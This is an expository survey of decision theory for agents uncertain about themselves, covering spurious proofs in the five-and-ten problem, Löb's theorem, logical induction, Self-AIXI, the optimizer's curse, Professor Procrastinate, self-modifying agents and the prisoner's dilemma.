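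By that test, credences and utilities are better candidates than available acts. Imagine a diner who can order salmon or steak. She thinks that only a good kitchen would have frogs' legs, and that steak is worth ordering only from a good kitchen. The waiter would bring her frogs' legs if she asked, but she is confident that he wouldn't, so by the standard formula she should order the salmon. But conditional on frogs' legs being available, she should order the steak.

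Isaacs and Levinstein describe a choice of this form and think the self-confident rule gives the right answer. But the kitchen's stock is a fact about the restaurant, and no internal state of the diner reflects it. If "ordering frogs' legs" counts as an available act, the rule requires her to respond to information she doesn't have, much as a rescuer would have to respond to the miners' unknown location. If it counts only as something she might try, as Schwarz's treatment of the light switch suggests, the rule loses this advantage but becomes much easier to build into an agent.

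### How long can the ignorance last?

An agent who acts on her credences can learn about them by watching what she does. Zollman and Dorst show why this matters with a bookmaker who adapts his offers. Before a coin toss, he pays Ruth $5 for ten tickets, each of which obliges her to pay him $1 if the coin lands heads. After the toss, he offers to sell one back for 99 cents.

- If the coin landed heads, she is certain of it and buys the ticket. He collects on the other nine, so she loses 0.99 + 9 − 5 = 4.99 dollars.
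- If it landed tails, she refuses. He then offers her the ten tickets and ten more like them for $10 in total, which seems fair to someone with a credence of one half. She accepts, all the tickets are worthless, and she loses 10 − 5 = 5 dollars.

Ruth can escape the second loss by learning from her refusal. She would have bought the first ticket if she had been certain of heads, so she can infer from the refusal that the coin landed tails. As Zollman and Dorst note, once she has learned her credences, she acts as the self-confident rule prescribes. The smoking robots could learn in the same way if they were self-confident, because smoking would reveal that they were smoke-lovers. For agents like these, the two rules may differ only until the agents first act in a way that reveals their own credences or desires to them.

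Zollman and Dorst conclude that self-ignorance can last only if acts are an unreliable guide to credences. They might be unreliable because people decide by imagining a few outcomes at random, each with a probability equal to their credence in it, rather than by consulting their credences directly. Someone whose credence in rain is 0.4 and who imagines ten outcomes will see rain in more than half of them about 17% of the time. She might then bet on rain at even odds, so taking the bet wouldn't prove that her credence was above one half.

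The same noise would also be a problem for the self-confident rule. If only a random sample of the agent's credences reaches the process that makes her choices, the process can't condition on her exact decision situation. After a misleading sample, she might bet her life that her credence was 0.6 when it was really 0.4. The rule therefore seems best suited to an agent whose credences and utilities reliably control its choices but don't reliably inform its beliefs about itself. A smoking robot fits that description, at least until it observes its own choice.

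## How can an agent compare its options if it might predict its own choice?

To compare two acts, an agent has to consider what would happen if it performed each of them, although it will perform only one. If it is already certain which one, the other act $A$ has probability zero, and the evidential formula is undefined because it divides by $P(A)$. The causal formula doesn't divide by $P(A)$, but it depends on what would happen if the agent did $A$. If a program can prove from its own code that it won't do $A$, supposing that it does is like supposing that 7 is even. Demski and Garrabrant point out that most accounts of counterfactual conditionals don't cover logical impossibilities.

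### How a program can talk itself out of ten dollars

In the five-and-ten problem, a program can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and money is all that matters to it. The world is a second program, which pays out 5 if the agent takes the five and 10 if it takes the ten. Each program has access to the other's code. Demski and Garrabrant's agent works as follows:

1. Spend a long time looking for proofs of statements of the form "If I take the five, I get $x$, and if I take the ten, I get $y$", where $x$ and $y$ are 0, 5 or 10.
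2. If one of these proofs has $x$ greater than $y$, take the five.
3. Otherwise, take the ten.

If the proof search is long enough, the agent always takes the five, though it seems obvious that no proof will have $x$ greater than $y$ and that the agent will therefore take the ten.

In logic, "if $p$, then $q$" is true whenever $p$ is false. Let $P$ be the statement "If I take the five, I get 5, and if I take the ten, I get 0." Suppose there is a proof of $P$. The agent will find it, take the five and get 5, so the first half of $P$ is true. The second half is also true because the agent doesn't take the ten. So if $P$ is provable, it is true, and the agent can work this out from its own code and the world program's code.

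This does not yet show that $P$ is provable. The missing step is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. With $\Box P$ for "$P$ is provable",

$$\Box(\Box P \rightarrow P) \rightarrow \Box P$$

If a system can prove "if $P$ is provable, then $P$ is true", it can prove $P$. The proof uses a sentence $S$, "If $S$ is provable, then $P$", which refers to itself much as a quine does.

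- Suppose $S$ is provable. The system can check that proof, so it can also prove that $S$ is provable. Together with $S$, this gives a proof of $P$.
- By assumption, $P$ is true if it is provable. So if $S$ is provable, $P$ is true.
- But that is exactly what $S$ states, so the system has now proved $S$. It follows that $S$ is provable, and therefore that $P$ is true.

The agent therefore finds a proof of $P$ and takes the five. Every statement it has proved is true, but it wrongly treats "if I take the ten, I get 0" as information about what taking the ten would bring. That statement is true only because the agent won't take the ten. Demski and Garrabrant call such a proof *spurious*. More thought doesn't help, because the longer the agent searches, the more likely it is to find the proof.

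The example depends partly on the agent's rule, which favours the five if any proof supports it. An agent that used the shortest proofs it found would take the ten here, because it is easy to prove what this world pays. But spurious proofs can be short too. If we rewrite the world's code in a more complicated way that pays the same amounts, they get hardly any longer, and the shortest proof might then be a spurious one.

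People have no trouble taking the ten. Demski suggests in a comment on the forum post *Decision Theory* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2018) that people may still make absurd predictions about the five, such as that they would have to be blind to take it. Such a prediction does no harm when it concerns the worse option, but the program makes the same kind of prediction about the better one.

### Near-certainty causes the same trouble

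No real program can be certain that its hardware will work, so arguably it should never give an act a probability of exactly zero. This keeps the formula defined, but the result can still be badly misleading. Suppose a program is almost sure it will take the $5. It expects to take the $10 only if a one-in-a-million fault occurs, and the same fault would make it drop the money 95% of the time. Taking the $10 then has an expected value of 0.05 × $10 = $0.50, so the program takes the $5.

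If the same program had started out almost sure of taking the ten, it would have valued the five at 0.05 × 5 = 0.25 dollars and taken the ten. Its beliefs are accurate in both cases because acting on them makes them true. When it takes the five, it can't learn from observing its own behaviour that it is losing 5 dollars each time.

A program can escape this problem by sometimes acting at random. If it chooses a bill at random 1% of the time, it will sometimes take the ten with its hardware in working order and find that it gets 10 dollars. After that, it takes the five only when a random choice lands on it, 0.5% of the time, so exploring costs it an average of 0.005 × 5 = 0.025 dollars per choice. Demski and Garrabrant add that the program must not be able to predict when it is about to explore. Otherwise it could treat exploring as a special case and learn nothing about its ordinary choices.

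Exploration is more dangerous when some acts are irreversible. As Garrabrant notes in the same discussion, a program that keeps trying random actions will sometimes do something like shut itself off. It could instead simulate worlds in which its random numbers came out differently and learn from those, but it would then have to assume that nothing else in its environment is also learning from them.

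Random acts can also have different results from deliberate ones. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone applying for a job as a security guard, with an interviewer who can read her source code. If she steals once in a thousand shifts because of a random number, the interviewer may not foresee it, or may see no point in punishing it. Her experience would then suggest that theft is profitable. But if she decided to steal for that reason, the interviewer would see this in her code and not hire her.

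In a simple guessing game, an agent picks heads or tails and wins if an opponent picks the same side. The opponent can't foresee the agent's pick but knows the probabilities, and always picks the side the agent is less likely to choose. If the agent picks heads 90% of the time, it loses whenever it picks heads and wins whenever it picks tails. It might conclude that it should switch to tails, but if it switched, it would lose with tails instead. Its best strategy is to toss a fair coin, but it can't discover this just by comparing its results when it picks heads with its results when it picks tails.

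### Refusing to be predictable

Another repair, the *chicken rule*, works without randomness. Before comparing its options, the agent looks for a proof that it won't perform some act, and if it finds one, it performs that act at once. In the five-and-ten problem, the agent can easily prove that taking the ten pays 10. If it could also prove that taking the ten pays 0, it could prove that it won't take the ten. The chicken rule would then make it take the ten, so its proof system would have proved something false. A system that proves only truths therefore contains no such spurious proof. According to Garrabrant, such an agent will eventually prove the correct payoff for each bill, so it takes the ten.

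This is a useful version of the contrary program from the diagonal argument. Because the agent would defy any proof about itself, it never finds one. One commenter couldn't see how an algorithm could act against its own algorithm. Vladimir Nesov replied that it never does. The rule states what the agent would do in a situation that the rule itself prevents.

The chicken rule can fail if the agent's theorem prover is haphazard. Garrabrant's example is a prover that finds "I take the five and 1 + 1 = 2" without separately finding "I take the five". The rule wouldn't apply, and the spurious argument could succeed. In a version for credences, an agent that is too sure of its next act does something else. This is a form of random exploration and has the same drawbacks. Under either version, the agent also can't know in advance what it will choose.

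An agent that instead ignores whatever it learns about its own output can still end up with the smaller bill. Garrabrant describes two copies of a program that each choose between the two bills and get nothing if they choose differently. Each copy ignores proofs about its own choice but can still prove, by Löb's theorem, that the other copy will take the five, which implies that taking the ten would pay nothing. It can also prove that they will choose alike, which implies that taking the ten would pay 10. If each copy takes the five when its proofs conflict, both get 5.

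To avoid this, each program would have to know that its copy will make the same choice as it does, without knowing what that choice is. Garrabrant doesn't know how to build a proof system with exactly this limitation.

### Credences about mathematics

A program that can't work out all the consequences of its code at once can assign probabilities to them. *Logical Induction* (2016) presents an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements, including statements about programs and about its own probabilities, and revises them at each time step. The probabilities work like prices for tickets that pay $1 if a statement is true. The algorithm sets these prices so that no efficient trading strategy can make unlimited profits at limited risk.

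Such an algorithm can deal with statements designed to contradict it. Suppose a statement is true exactly when the algorithm gives it a probability below 50% on a certain day. The algorithm would be wrong if it were certain that the statement was true, or certain that it was false. For a series of such statements, one for each day, its probabilities converge on 50%. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) compares this to a person whose confidence is read by a brain scanner with a threshold of 80%. Her confidence would stay so close to 80% that she couldn't tell whether the scanner would find it above or below.

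The algorithm also comes to trust its future probabilities, in roughly the sense that Jane, with her two bets on rain, did not. Its current probability for a statement is at least 95%, conditional on its later probability for that statement being above 95%.

Even an agent that knows its own beliefs accurately may not know what would happen if it did something it never does. Suppose its credence that it will take the ten is one in a million. An error of one in a million in its credence that it will take the ten and get nothing could then raise its credence that it gets nothing, given that it takes the ten, from 0 to 1. An agent that has taken the five every day can keep expecting to take it, and nothing it observes will correct its estimate for the ten. Logical induction therefore still needs exploration or something like it. Its guarantees also hold only in the long run, so they are little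 help to an agent with a deadline.

### Can someone who is deciding also predict?

Some philosophers think an agent can't have credences about her own acts while deciding between them. Wolfgang Spohn argued for this in 1977 and Isaac Levi in 1989, and Levi's slogan was that deliberation crowds out prediction. Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, gives the example of someone who may think in the afternoon that she will probably choose red wine over white at dinner. If Levi is right, she can't keep that credence once she starts to deliberate.

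One argument for this view relies on measuring credences by bets. Suppose an agent values red wine a dollar more than white, and she can pay 5 dollars for a ticket that pays 10 if she drinks white. Even if she was 99% sure she would have red, she can buy the ticket, drink white and end up 4 dollars better off than if she had red without the ticket. Her willingness to buy therefore doesn't show how likely she thought she was to drink white. But bets may simply be a poor way to measure this credence. Her friends can predict what she will drink from what she usually orders, and she has the same evidence.

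A second argument is that credences about her own choice would be useless, because she should choose by comparing the wines. They are useless in the causal formula, which doesn't include the probability of the act, but the evidential formula divides by that probability. Hájek also suggests many other roles for such credences. Vavova describes the view Hájek attacks as a claim about rationality, that someone who is deliberating shouldn't take into account evidence about what she is likely to do. This version still allows her to have the evidence.

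In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, a reply to his critic Wlodek Rabinowicz, Levi also defended the weaker claim that a deliberating agent must regard each of her options as a serious possibility. An option can meet this condition and still have probability 0, just as a dart has probability 0 of hitting any exact point on the board but must hit one of them. Rabinowicz's weak thesis, as Levi interprets it, rules out credences of 0 and 1. Excluding those values would be enough to make the evidential formula well defined, but it wouldn't help the program that expects to take the ten only if its hardware fails, because that program already gives taking the ten a probability of one in a million.

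Liu and Price argue in *Ramsey and Joyce on deliberation and prediction* that much of the dispute is about words. If a credence is a disposition to bet, as Frank Ramsey held, then deliberation crowds out prediction, as Levi's thesis says, but a small extension of Ramsey's model allows both. James Joyce rejects Levi's thesis, yet Liu and Price think he accepts much the same principle under another name. They trace this principle to the way people answer questions about their own minds. For example, someone who asks herself whether she will have red wine usually answers by considering whether to have it.

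*Prediction and Decision* (2026) makes a similar distinction between predicting an action and deciding on it. Like a prediction, a decision gives someone a view of her future, but that view is based on reasons for acting rather than evidence of what is likely. Suppose neuroscientists have put a chip in her brain that controls her thoughts, and they tell her it will send her for a walk at lunchtime. She can predict the walk without having decided to take it.

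The five-and-ten program doesn't make this distinction. It derives a fact about its act from its own decision rule and then uses that fact as a reason for the act. A person who is sure she will take the ten can still compare the two bills by value, so the trouble seems to come from using the prediction this way, not from the prediction itself. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) considers the thesis, more modest than Levi's, that nobody can *always* predict what a free agent will do, even if the agent doesn't choose at random and the predictor has full information about it. The contrary program shows that this is true at least of predictions the agent sees.

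### An agent that predicts its later choices

An agent that plans ahead also has to consider its later choices. It can either work out what would be best at each later step or predict what it will actually do. Marcus Hutter's AIXI, a theoretical agent proposed in 2000 that no computer could run, takes the first approach. It considers every computable environment it might be in, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and searches through all the ways it could act in future.

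Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, define a variant called Self-AIXI that takes the second approach. It is unsure of its own *policy*, the rule that determines how it acts after each possible history, and learns about it by observing what it does. Let $w(\nu \mid h)$ be its credence in environment $\nu$ after history $h$, and $\omega(\pi \mid h)$ its credence that its policy is $\pi$. If $Q^{\pi}_{\nu}(h,a)$ is the reward it would expect in environment $\nu$ from doing $a$ now and following $\pi$ afterwards, it chooses the act that maximises

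$$Q(h,a) = \sum_{\pi} \omega(\pi \mid h) \sum_{\nu} w(\nu \mid h)\, Q^{\pi}_{\nu}(h,a)$$

The agent optimises only its present act and predicts its later ones. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) suggests that people plan in much the same way, since they plan without knowing which strategy they will end up following.

Catt and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, Self-AIXI eventually performs as well as AIXI. One assumption is that the policies it considers include its own. Another is, roughly, that the acts it avoids wouldn't leave it much further from the best possible performance than the acts it chooses. They conjecture that this holds except in exotic cases.

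A simple example shows why the second assumption is necessary. Every day an agent can either accept 4 units of reward or open a door, behind which it can choose between 10 and 0. If it opened the door, it would take the 10, because only one step would remain. But suppose its credence that it would take the 10 is only 0.3, and its other actions give it no evidence about this. It estimates that opening the door is worth 0.3 × 10 = 3, so it accepts the 4 every day and never learns that it would have taken the 10. AIXI would plan both steps and collect the 10.

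In *A Model-Free Universal AI*, Kim and Lee (2026) call the assumptions in the original proof unjustified and replace them with random exploration. An agent that sometimes opens the door at random will learn that it takes the 10, and will then start opening the door on purpose. They prove that with exploration Self-AIXI comes close to optimal performance, and that the less it explores, the closer it can get. They still have to assume that the agent's hypotheses include the truth about its own behaviour. For their own agent, which also predicts the results of its own policy, they meet the corresponding condition with a reflective oracle, which no computer can implement.

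Exploration is still dangerous when acts are irreversible, even with a proof of this kind. Catt and colleagues remark that agents certain to become optimal in every environment "also die with certainty". The proofs compare an agent with the best it could do from its current position, so an agent that has destroyed itself still counts as optimal.

### Treating the agent's actions as part of the world

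Self-AIXI has separate beliefs about itself and its environment. An agent is part of the world, so it might seem better to explain both in the same way. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) studies an agent that does this, called joint AIXI. It treats its actions and observations as one sequence and looks for programs that could have produced all of it. Its own actions are then evidence about which program is running, so it reasons much like an evidential decision theorist.

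Wyeth and Hutter test joint AIXI on a very simple environment, in which the agent outputs 0 or 1 and receives that number as its reward. Ordinary AIXI soon learns that the reward equals its action, whatever actions it takes. Joint AIXI gives weight to a hypothesis only if it also predicts the agent's actions well, and those actions can be harder to compute than its hypotheses allow. Wyeth and Hutter show that for some sequences of actions, its credence in the correct next reward does not converge to 1.

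This failure occurs on sequences that an adversary might choose, and joint AIXI might never produce them itself. Its probabilities also don't always add up to 1, because it allows for the sequence ending. If we rescale them so that they do, joint AIXI learns this environment and every other one that involves no chance. So in this example, it assigns too much probability to the sequence ending before another reward, rather than expecting the wrong reward. It is not known whether rescaling also works in environments that involve chance.

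Wyeth and Hutter think a better solution is reflective AIXI, which uses a reflective oracle so that the agent's own behaviour is no harder to compute than the environments it considers. The agent can then include itself among its hypotheses and learn about itself as it learns about anything else. A computer can approximate the agent's choices ever more closely, but the model still relies on unlimited computation. Wyeth and Hutter consider this a serious limitation and say it is unclear how such an agent would treat improvements to itself.

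## How should an agent allow for its own errors in calculation and follow-through?

An agent that knows what it wants can still misjudge which option would best achieve it, or choose well and then fail to follow through. It can plan for both kinds of error only if it has some idea of how often it makes them and how large they are.

### Why the best-looking option disappoints

Suppose a traveller estimates how much utility she would get from each of several holidays. Her estimates are unbiased, meaning that her errors for any one holiday would average zero over many repeated calculations. She will still tend to overestimate the holiday she picks, because an estimate is more likely to be the highest if its error is positive. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect the optimizer's curse. They compare each estimate with the option's true value, meaning the value the agent would find with unlimited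 time, money and computing power.

The proof is short. Let $\mu_i$ be the true value of option $i$ and $V_i$ her estimate of it. Let $i^*$ be the option with the highest estimate and $j$ the option that is really best. Then

$$V_{i^*} - \mu_{i^*} \;\ge\; V_{i^*} - \mu_j \;\ge\; V_j - \mu_j$$

The first step holds because no option is truly better than $j$, and the second because no option has a higher estimate than $i^*$. The last term is zero on average, since her estimate of $j$ is unbiased. So on average, her estimate of the option she picks is either too high or exactly right.

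To see how large the effect can be, suppose three holidays all have a true value of 0, and her errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Her highest estimate is below $v$ only if all three are. This has probability $\Phi(v)^3$, where $\Phi(v)$ is the probability that a single estimate is below $v$. If $\varphi$ is the probability density of a single estimate, the average of the highest one is

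$$\int v \cdot 3\,\Phi(v)^2\,\varphi(v)\,dv = \frac{3}{2\sqrt{\pi}} \approx 0.85$$

The average overestimate is 0.56 for two options, 1.03 for four and 1.54 for ten. It is smaller if the options really differ, because the best one then often has the highest estimate even without a lucky error. With true values of −1, 0 and 1, the traveller picks the best holiday 73% of the time and overestimates her choice by 0.54 on average. (The original paper gave 0.22, but Smith and Winkler (2007) published a correction after a reader found an error in their simulation.) Errors that all the estimates share also do less damage. If she overrates sunshine and all the holidays are equally sunny, every estimate rises by the same amount and her choice stays the same.

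When the three holidays are equally good, it doesn't matter which one she picks, but she can lose by comparing them with an option whose value she knows better. Suppose she could also go back to a lake that she knows is worth 0.5. About 67% of the time, at least one of the three estimates will be above 0.5, and she will give up the lake for a holiday worth 0.

### What the correction requires

Smith and Winkler advise the agent to treat her estimates sceptically and combine them with what she would have expected before doing the calculation. Suppose the true values of holidays are normally distributed around $m$ with standard deviation $\tau$, and her estimate $V$ has a normal error with standard deviation $\sigma$. By Bayes' rule, the expected true value given her estimate is

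$$m + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\,(V - m)$$

The noisier the estimate, the closer the corrected value is to $m$. If she ranks the options by their corrected values, she should no longer expect to be disappointed. Each corrected value is already what she should expect given her calculations, so picking the highest adds no bias.

If all her estimates are equally noisy and she expected the same of every holiday, the correction doesn't change which one she picks. It can when some estimates are noisier than others. Suppose $m$ is 5 and $\tau$ is 2. She estimates a cottage she has rented before at 10, with $\sigma$ = 1, and a mountain trek unlike anything she has done at 12, with $\sigma$ = 4. The corrected values are 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 9 for the cottage and 5 + 0.2 × 7 = 6.4 for the trek, so she should rent the cottage.

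But she has to know how bad her estimates are. If she thought the trek estimate was as reliable as the other one, she would correct it to 10.6, choose the trek and lose 2.6 on average. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) asks where an agent can get these probability distributions. One source is the estimates themselves. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog at Columbia University, notes that Smith and Winkler's paper and another published a year later both use *hierarchical* models, which can estimate the distribution of true values from many options at once. The spread of the estimates isn't enough, though, because their variance is $\tau^2+\sigma^2$. A variance of 20 could mean that holidays differ a lot and she judges them well, or that they are similar and she judges them badly.

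She could learn more about $\sigma$ by repeating the calculation on another day, much as Keswani and colleagues showed people the same pair of kidney patients twice. This would reveal errors that vary from day to day but not a mistake she makes every time. Comparing her estimates with how her holidays turned out would catch some of the mistakes she repeats. But she only has results for the holidays she chose, so even unbiased estimates will look too optimistic unless she allows for how she chose them.

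### Professor Procrastinate

Errors in follow-through raise a different problem, because the agent is responsible for them. The usual example comes from Holly Goldman (1978), and Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter (1986) discuss a version of it. A student asks Professor Procrastinate to comment on a paper before a job talk. He will get a first-rate job if she agrees and writes the comments, a second-rate job if she declines, because he will ask someone else, and no job if she agrees but never writes them. She could write them, but if she agreed, she would put them off until it was too late.

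Let the three outcomes be worth 10, 0 and −10, and suppose she isn't certain that she would fail. If her credence that she would finish is $p$, agreeing is worth

$$10p - 10(1-p) = 20p - 10$$

so she should agree only if $p$ is above one half. She needn't be able to predict her later choice with certainty, which may be impossible, since a rough probability is enough.

This calculation treats her future failings as facts outside her control, and philosophers disagree about whether she may treat them that way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) sets out the two main positions. *Actualists* judge an act by what would happen if the agent did it, including what she would go on to do, so they hold that Procrastinate ought to decline. *Possibilists* hold that an agent ought to do whatever is part of the best course of action open to her over her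 whole life. Procrastinate can agree and then write the comments, so on their view she ought to agree.

Possibilists object that actualism excuses people from their duties because of their own bad character. In one case, a murderer will kill ten people tomorrow if he kills nobody today, but nobody tomorrow if he kills one person today. He could easily kill no one on either day, yet actualism implies that he ought to kill someone today. Actualists reply that possibilism can require people to act in ways that bring about the worst outcome. Even if the student would kill himself without a job offer, possibilism implies that Procrastinate ought to agree to write, though she won't do it. Christopher Woodard adds a case about self-interest, in which a man who is afraid of flying would not board the plane if he bought a ticket. That seems clearly relevant to whether he should buy one.

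Jackson and Pargetter, who were actualists, accepted both that Procrastinate ought to decline and that she ought to agree and write the comments. She can't do both, but they argued that she can still do everything she ought to do. In a passage quoted in the blog post *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009), they point out that if she did agree and write the comments, the claim that she wouldn't write them if she agreed would be false. She would then have had no duty to decline. This avoids a contradiction, but it doesn't tell her what to say to the student.

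Possibilists usually respond to the bad outcomes by distinguishing two kinds of obligation. They say Procrastinate has an unconditional obligation to agree and write, and a conditional obligation to decline given that she won't write. If she has to answer the student now and believes she will fail, possibilists and actualists can both advise her to decline. They still disagree about whether declining is what she ought to do or a failure to meet her unconditional obligation.

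What she can now control seems more important. Goldman later proposed that someone can perform a future act only if she would perform it if she now wanted to. If a firm resolution today would get the comments written, Procrastinate can't cite her laziness as a reason to decline. If no resolution would work, she has to plan around her laziness. She may have better plans than declining. Suppose $p$ is 0.4, so that agreeing is worth −2, but a colleague offers to check on her every day. If this has a disutility of 1 and raises $p$ to 0.7, agreeing is worth 14 − 10 − 1 = 3.

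All of this depends on her estimate of $p$. If she thinks it is 0.7 when it is 0.4, she will keep letting students down. If she makes the opposite mistake, she will keep declining, and she won't discover the error unless she sometimes agrees as an experiment.

### Learning the wrong lesson from one's own behaviour

Someone who overestimates herself will often be surprised by what she does, but she may not correct her view of herself as a result. The smoker in the model by Heidhues and colleagues changed his beliefs about smoking instead. The model also shows how large such false beliefs become.

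Suppose each extra hour at parties reduces a student's future utility by 10 units. When he decides how long to stay, he counts only 70% of this loss but believes he counts 90%. He judges how much fun a party will be by giving equal weight to what parties are usually like and what he has heard about this one. Afterwards, he remembers how long he stayed but not what he had heard.

At first he stays longer than he expected, as if each hour had been 2 units more enjoyable. He concludes that he must have heard good things about the party. Since such news makes up only half of his judgement, it would have to have been 4 units better than it was to explain his behaviour. He draws the same conclusion after every party, and comes to believe that the average party is 4 units an hour more fun than it is. In general, if $\Theta$ is the true average and $\tilde\theta$ the average he comes to believe in,

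$$\tilde\theta = \Theta + \frac{\tilde\beta - \beta}{1-l}\,\kappa$$

Here $\kappa$ is the future cost, $\beta$ the share of it he counts, $\tilde\beta$ the share he thinks he counts, and $l$ the weight he gives to the average party.

His new belief makes him stay even longer. He includes half of the 4 imaginary units of fun in each decision, and subtracting those 2 units from the 7 units of cost that he counts leaves 5. He acts as if he counted only 50% of the future cost, which is worse than if he had known all along that he counted 70%. Like the smoker, he comes to predict his behaviour perfectly, because he thinks he counts 9 units of cost and expects 4 extra units of fun, which also leaves 5.

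Heidhues and colleagues prove that this happens widely. Their main result covers problems, such as deciding how much of something to consume, in which a good average and good news about the present occasion push the agent's choice in the same direction. In these problems, an agent whose mistake about his motives affects his choices ends up worse off than one who knows his true motives, by both his actual utility function and the one he wishes he had. The result also holds for good habits. Someone who exercises less than he planned comes to believe that exercise is unpleasant, and then exercises even less.

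The result can fail for decisions about when to do something. Suppose a man puts off work because he gives too little weight to how busy he will be later. He infers that he is usually very busy, so an average day seems quieter than usual to him, and he does a reasonable amount of work, as a more patient person would. Heidhues and colleagues offer this only as a possibility, and in other versions of the problem his mistake does harm.

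The student's mistake lasts partly because he doesn't remember how much he enjoyed each party, so a diary might help. But in a variant of the model, he feels an urge to go without knowing why, and interprets that urge through his mistaken view of himself. Remembering his enjoyment then makes no difference. He would have to change his view of himself, and the model suggests this can help even if his motives stay the same. In another application, an employer who believes he is unprejudiced explains his biased hiring by deciding the other group is less deserving, which makes him more biased. Telling him about his prejudice can reduce the bias without removing the prejudice.

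### Agents that can rewrite themselves

A program may be able to change its own decision procedure, so an error today could affect all its later decisions. Steve Omohundro argued that intelligent systems will tend to preserve their goals, because a future version that shares a goal is more likely to achieve it. Tom Everitt and colleagues proved a related result in 2016, that the option to self-modify does no harm to an agent that is a perfect maximiser, foresees the effects of changing itself, and judges those effects by its present utility function.

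Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, studied what happens when an agent is slightly imperfect. At every step, their agent acts and chooses the policy it will use at the next step. It gets a utility between 0 and 1 at each step, and values utility $\gamma$ times as much for each step it is delayed, where $\gamma$ is less than 1. The most it can expect in total is therefore $1/(1-\gamma)$. Changing its policy doesn't directly affect the environment or its utility, and no human can step in to correct the agent.

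An *$\varepsilon$-optimiser* is an agent whose expected utility is at most $\varepsilon$ below the best possible. If an agent meets this standard when it starts, the most that it can expect to be losing by step $t$ is

$$\min\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma^{\,t-1}},\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

This is because a loss of $\delta$ at step $t$ counts for only $\gamma^{t-1}\delta$ when discounted to the start. With $\gamma$ = 0.9 and $\varepsilon$ = 0.1, the loss can reach about 1 by step 23. By step 45 it can reach 10, which is everything the agent could still have gained. For example, an agent might act perfectly for 44 steps while choosing a series of successors, the last of which gains nothing from then on. Discounted to the start, this loss is less than 0.1. With $\gamma$ = 0.99, the same collapse would take about 690 steps.

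By its own discounted standard, the agent never expects to lose more than $\varepsilon$. The deterioration matters to people who care about the distant future and discount only to make the calculation manageable. It is a worst case, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that every such agent will deteriorate this way. The result relies on requiring the agent to be nearly optimal only at the start. An agent that stayed within $\varepsilon$ of the best at every step would never lose more than $\varepsilon$.

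Mistakes in the agent's knowledge don't grow in this way if it optimises perfectly. Suppose its utility function is wrong by at most 0.01 at each step. With $\gamma$ = 0.9, it loses at most 2 × 0.01/(1 − 0.9) = 0.2 out of a possible 10, however long it runs. The corresponding limit for errors of 0.01 in its predicted probabilities is about 1.65. An incorrect discount factor also causes a loss that doesn't increase over time. A perfect optimiser judges every proposed change by its nearly correct knowledge and rejects those that look worse, so its successors do no worse than it would have done. When $\varepsilon$ is zero, the analysis reproduces Everitt and colleagues' result, though only with probability 1 and not in every case.

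So for an agent that can rewrite itself, a slightly wrong utility function may be less dangerous than a slightly unreliable decision procedure. This is reassuring only if the utility function is nearly right, because a perfect optimiser would preserve a badly wrong one just as carefully, and the model includes no way for anyone to correct it.

Tětek and colleagues doubt that knowing $\varepsilon$ would necessarily help an agent in their model protect itself, because its reasoning about its errors is subject to the same errors. They ask whether an agent that could reason about its errors more accurately would be more reluctant to modify itself. The optimizer's curse suggests that it should be. Suppose an agent considers ten changes to its code, each of which would make it worse by 0.5, and estimates their effects with independent normal errors of standard deviation 1. On average, the change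 that looks best will seem to be an improvement of 1.54 − 0.5 = 1.04.

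## Can agents cooperate when they are unsure how they themselves decide?

If two agents think in much the same way, each can treat its own choice as a clue to what the other will do. The usual test of whether it should act on that clue is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each decide, without communicating, whether to cooperate or defect, and each cares only about its own payoff:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
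|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 5 | 1 |

Suppose an agent gives probability $p$ to the other player making the same choice as it does, whichever choice that is. By the formula of evidential decision theory (EDT), the two acts are worth

$$EU(\text{cooperate}) = 3p, \qquad EU(\text{defect}) = p + 5(1-p) = 5 - 4p$$

Cooperating is better when $7p$ is greater than 5, which means $p$ must be above 5/7, or about 0.71. At $p$ = 0.8, for example, cooperating is worth 2.4 and defecting 1.8.

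Causal decision theory (CDT) recommends defecting whatever $p$ is. The agent's choice has no effect on the other player's, so CDT uses the same credence $x$ that the other will cooperate for both acts. Cooperating is worth $3x$ and defecting is worth $5x + (1 − x) = 1 + 4x$, so defecting is always better by at least 1. This holds even if the other player is an exact copy. Two copies that follow CDT get 1 each when they could have had 3 each. A causal decision theorist can answer, as in Newcomb's problem, that each of them would still have done worse by cooperating.

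### When a choice is evidence about someone else

An EDT agent can lose its reason to cooperate by learning more about itself. Suppose two sisters share a temperament, equally likely to be trusting or wary. Trusting people cooperate 90% of the time and wary people 10%. If one sister cooperates, she is probably trusting, so the probability that the other cooperates too is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Likewise, if one defects, the probability that the other defects is 0.82. Since 0.82 is above 5/7, she should cooperate according to EDT.

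Now suppose she finds out that she is trusting. Her sister has a 90% chance of cooperating whatever she does, so cooperating is worth 2.7 and defecting 4.6, and EDT agrees with CDT that she should defect. This is the tickle defence again, with her temperament in place of the craving. She doesn't even need to be certain. EDT recommends cooperating only while her credence that she is trusting lies between about 9% and 85%. (As with the smoking lesion, the percentages would have to come from people who don't all follow EDT.)

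Exact copies are harder to separate in this way. Even if a program has the full code that it and its copy run, its choice is still evidence about the copy's choice until it works out what the code will do. Once the program is certain that it will defect, the probability that the copy cooperates given that the program itself cooperates is undefined.

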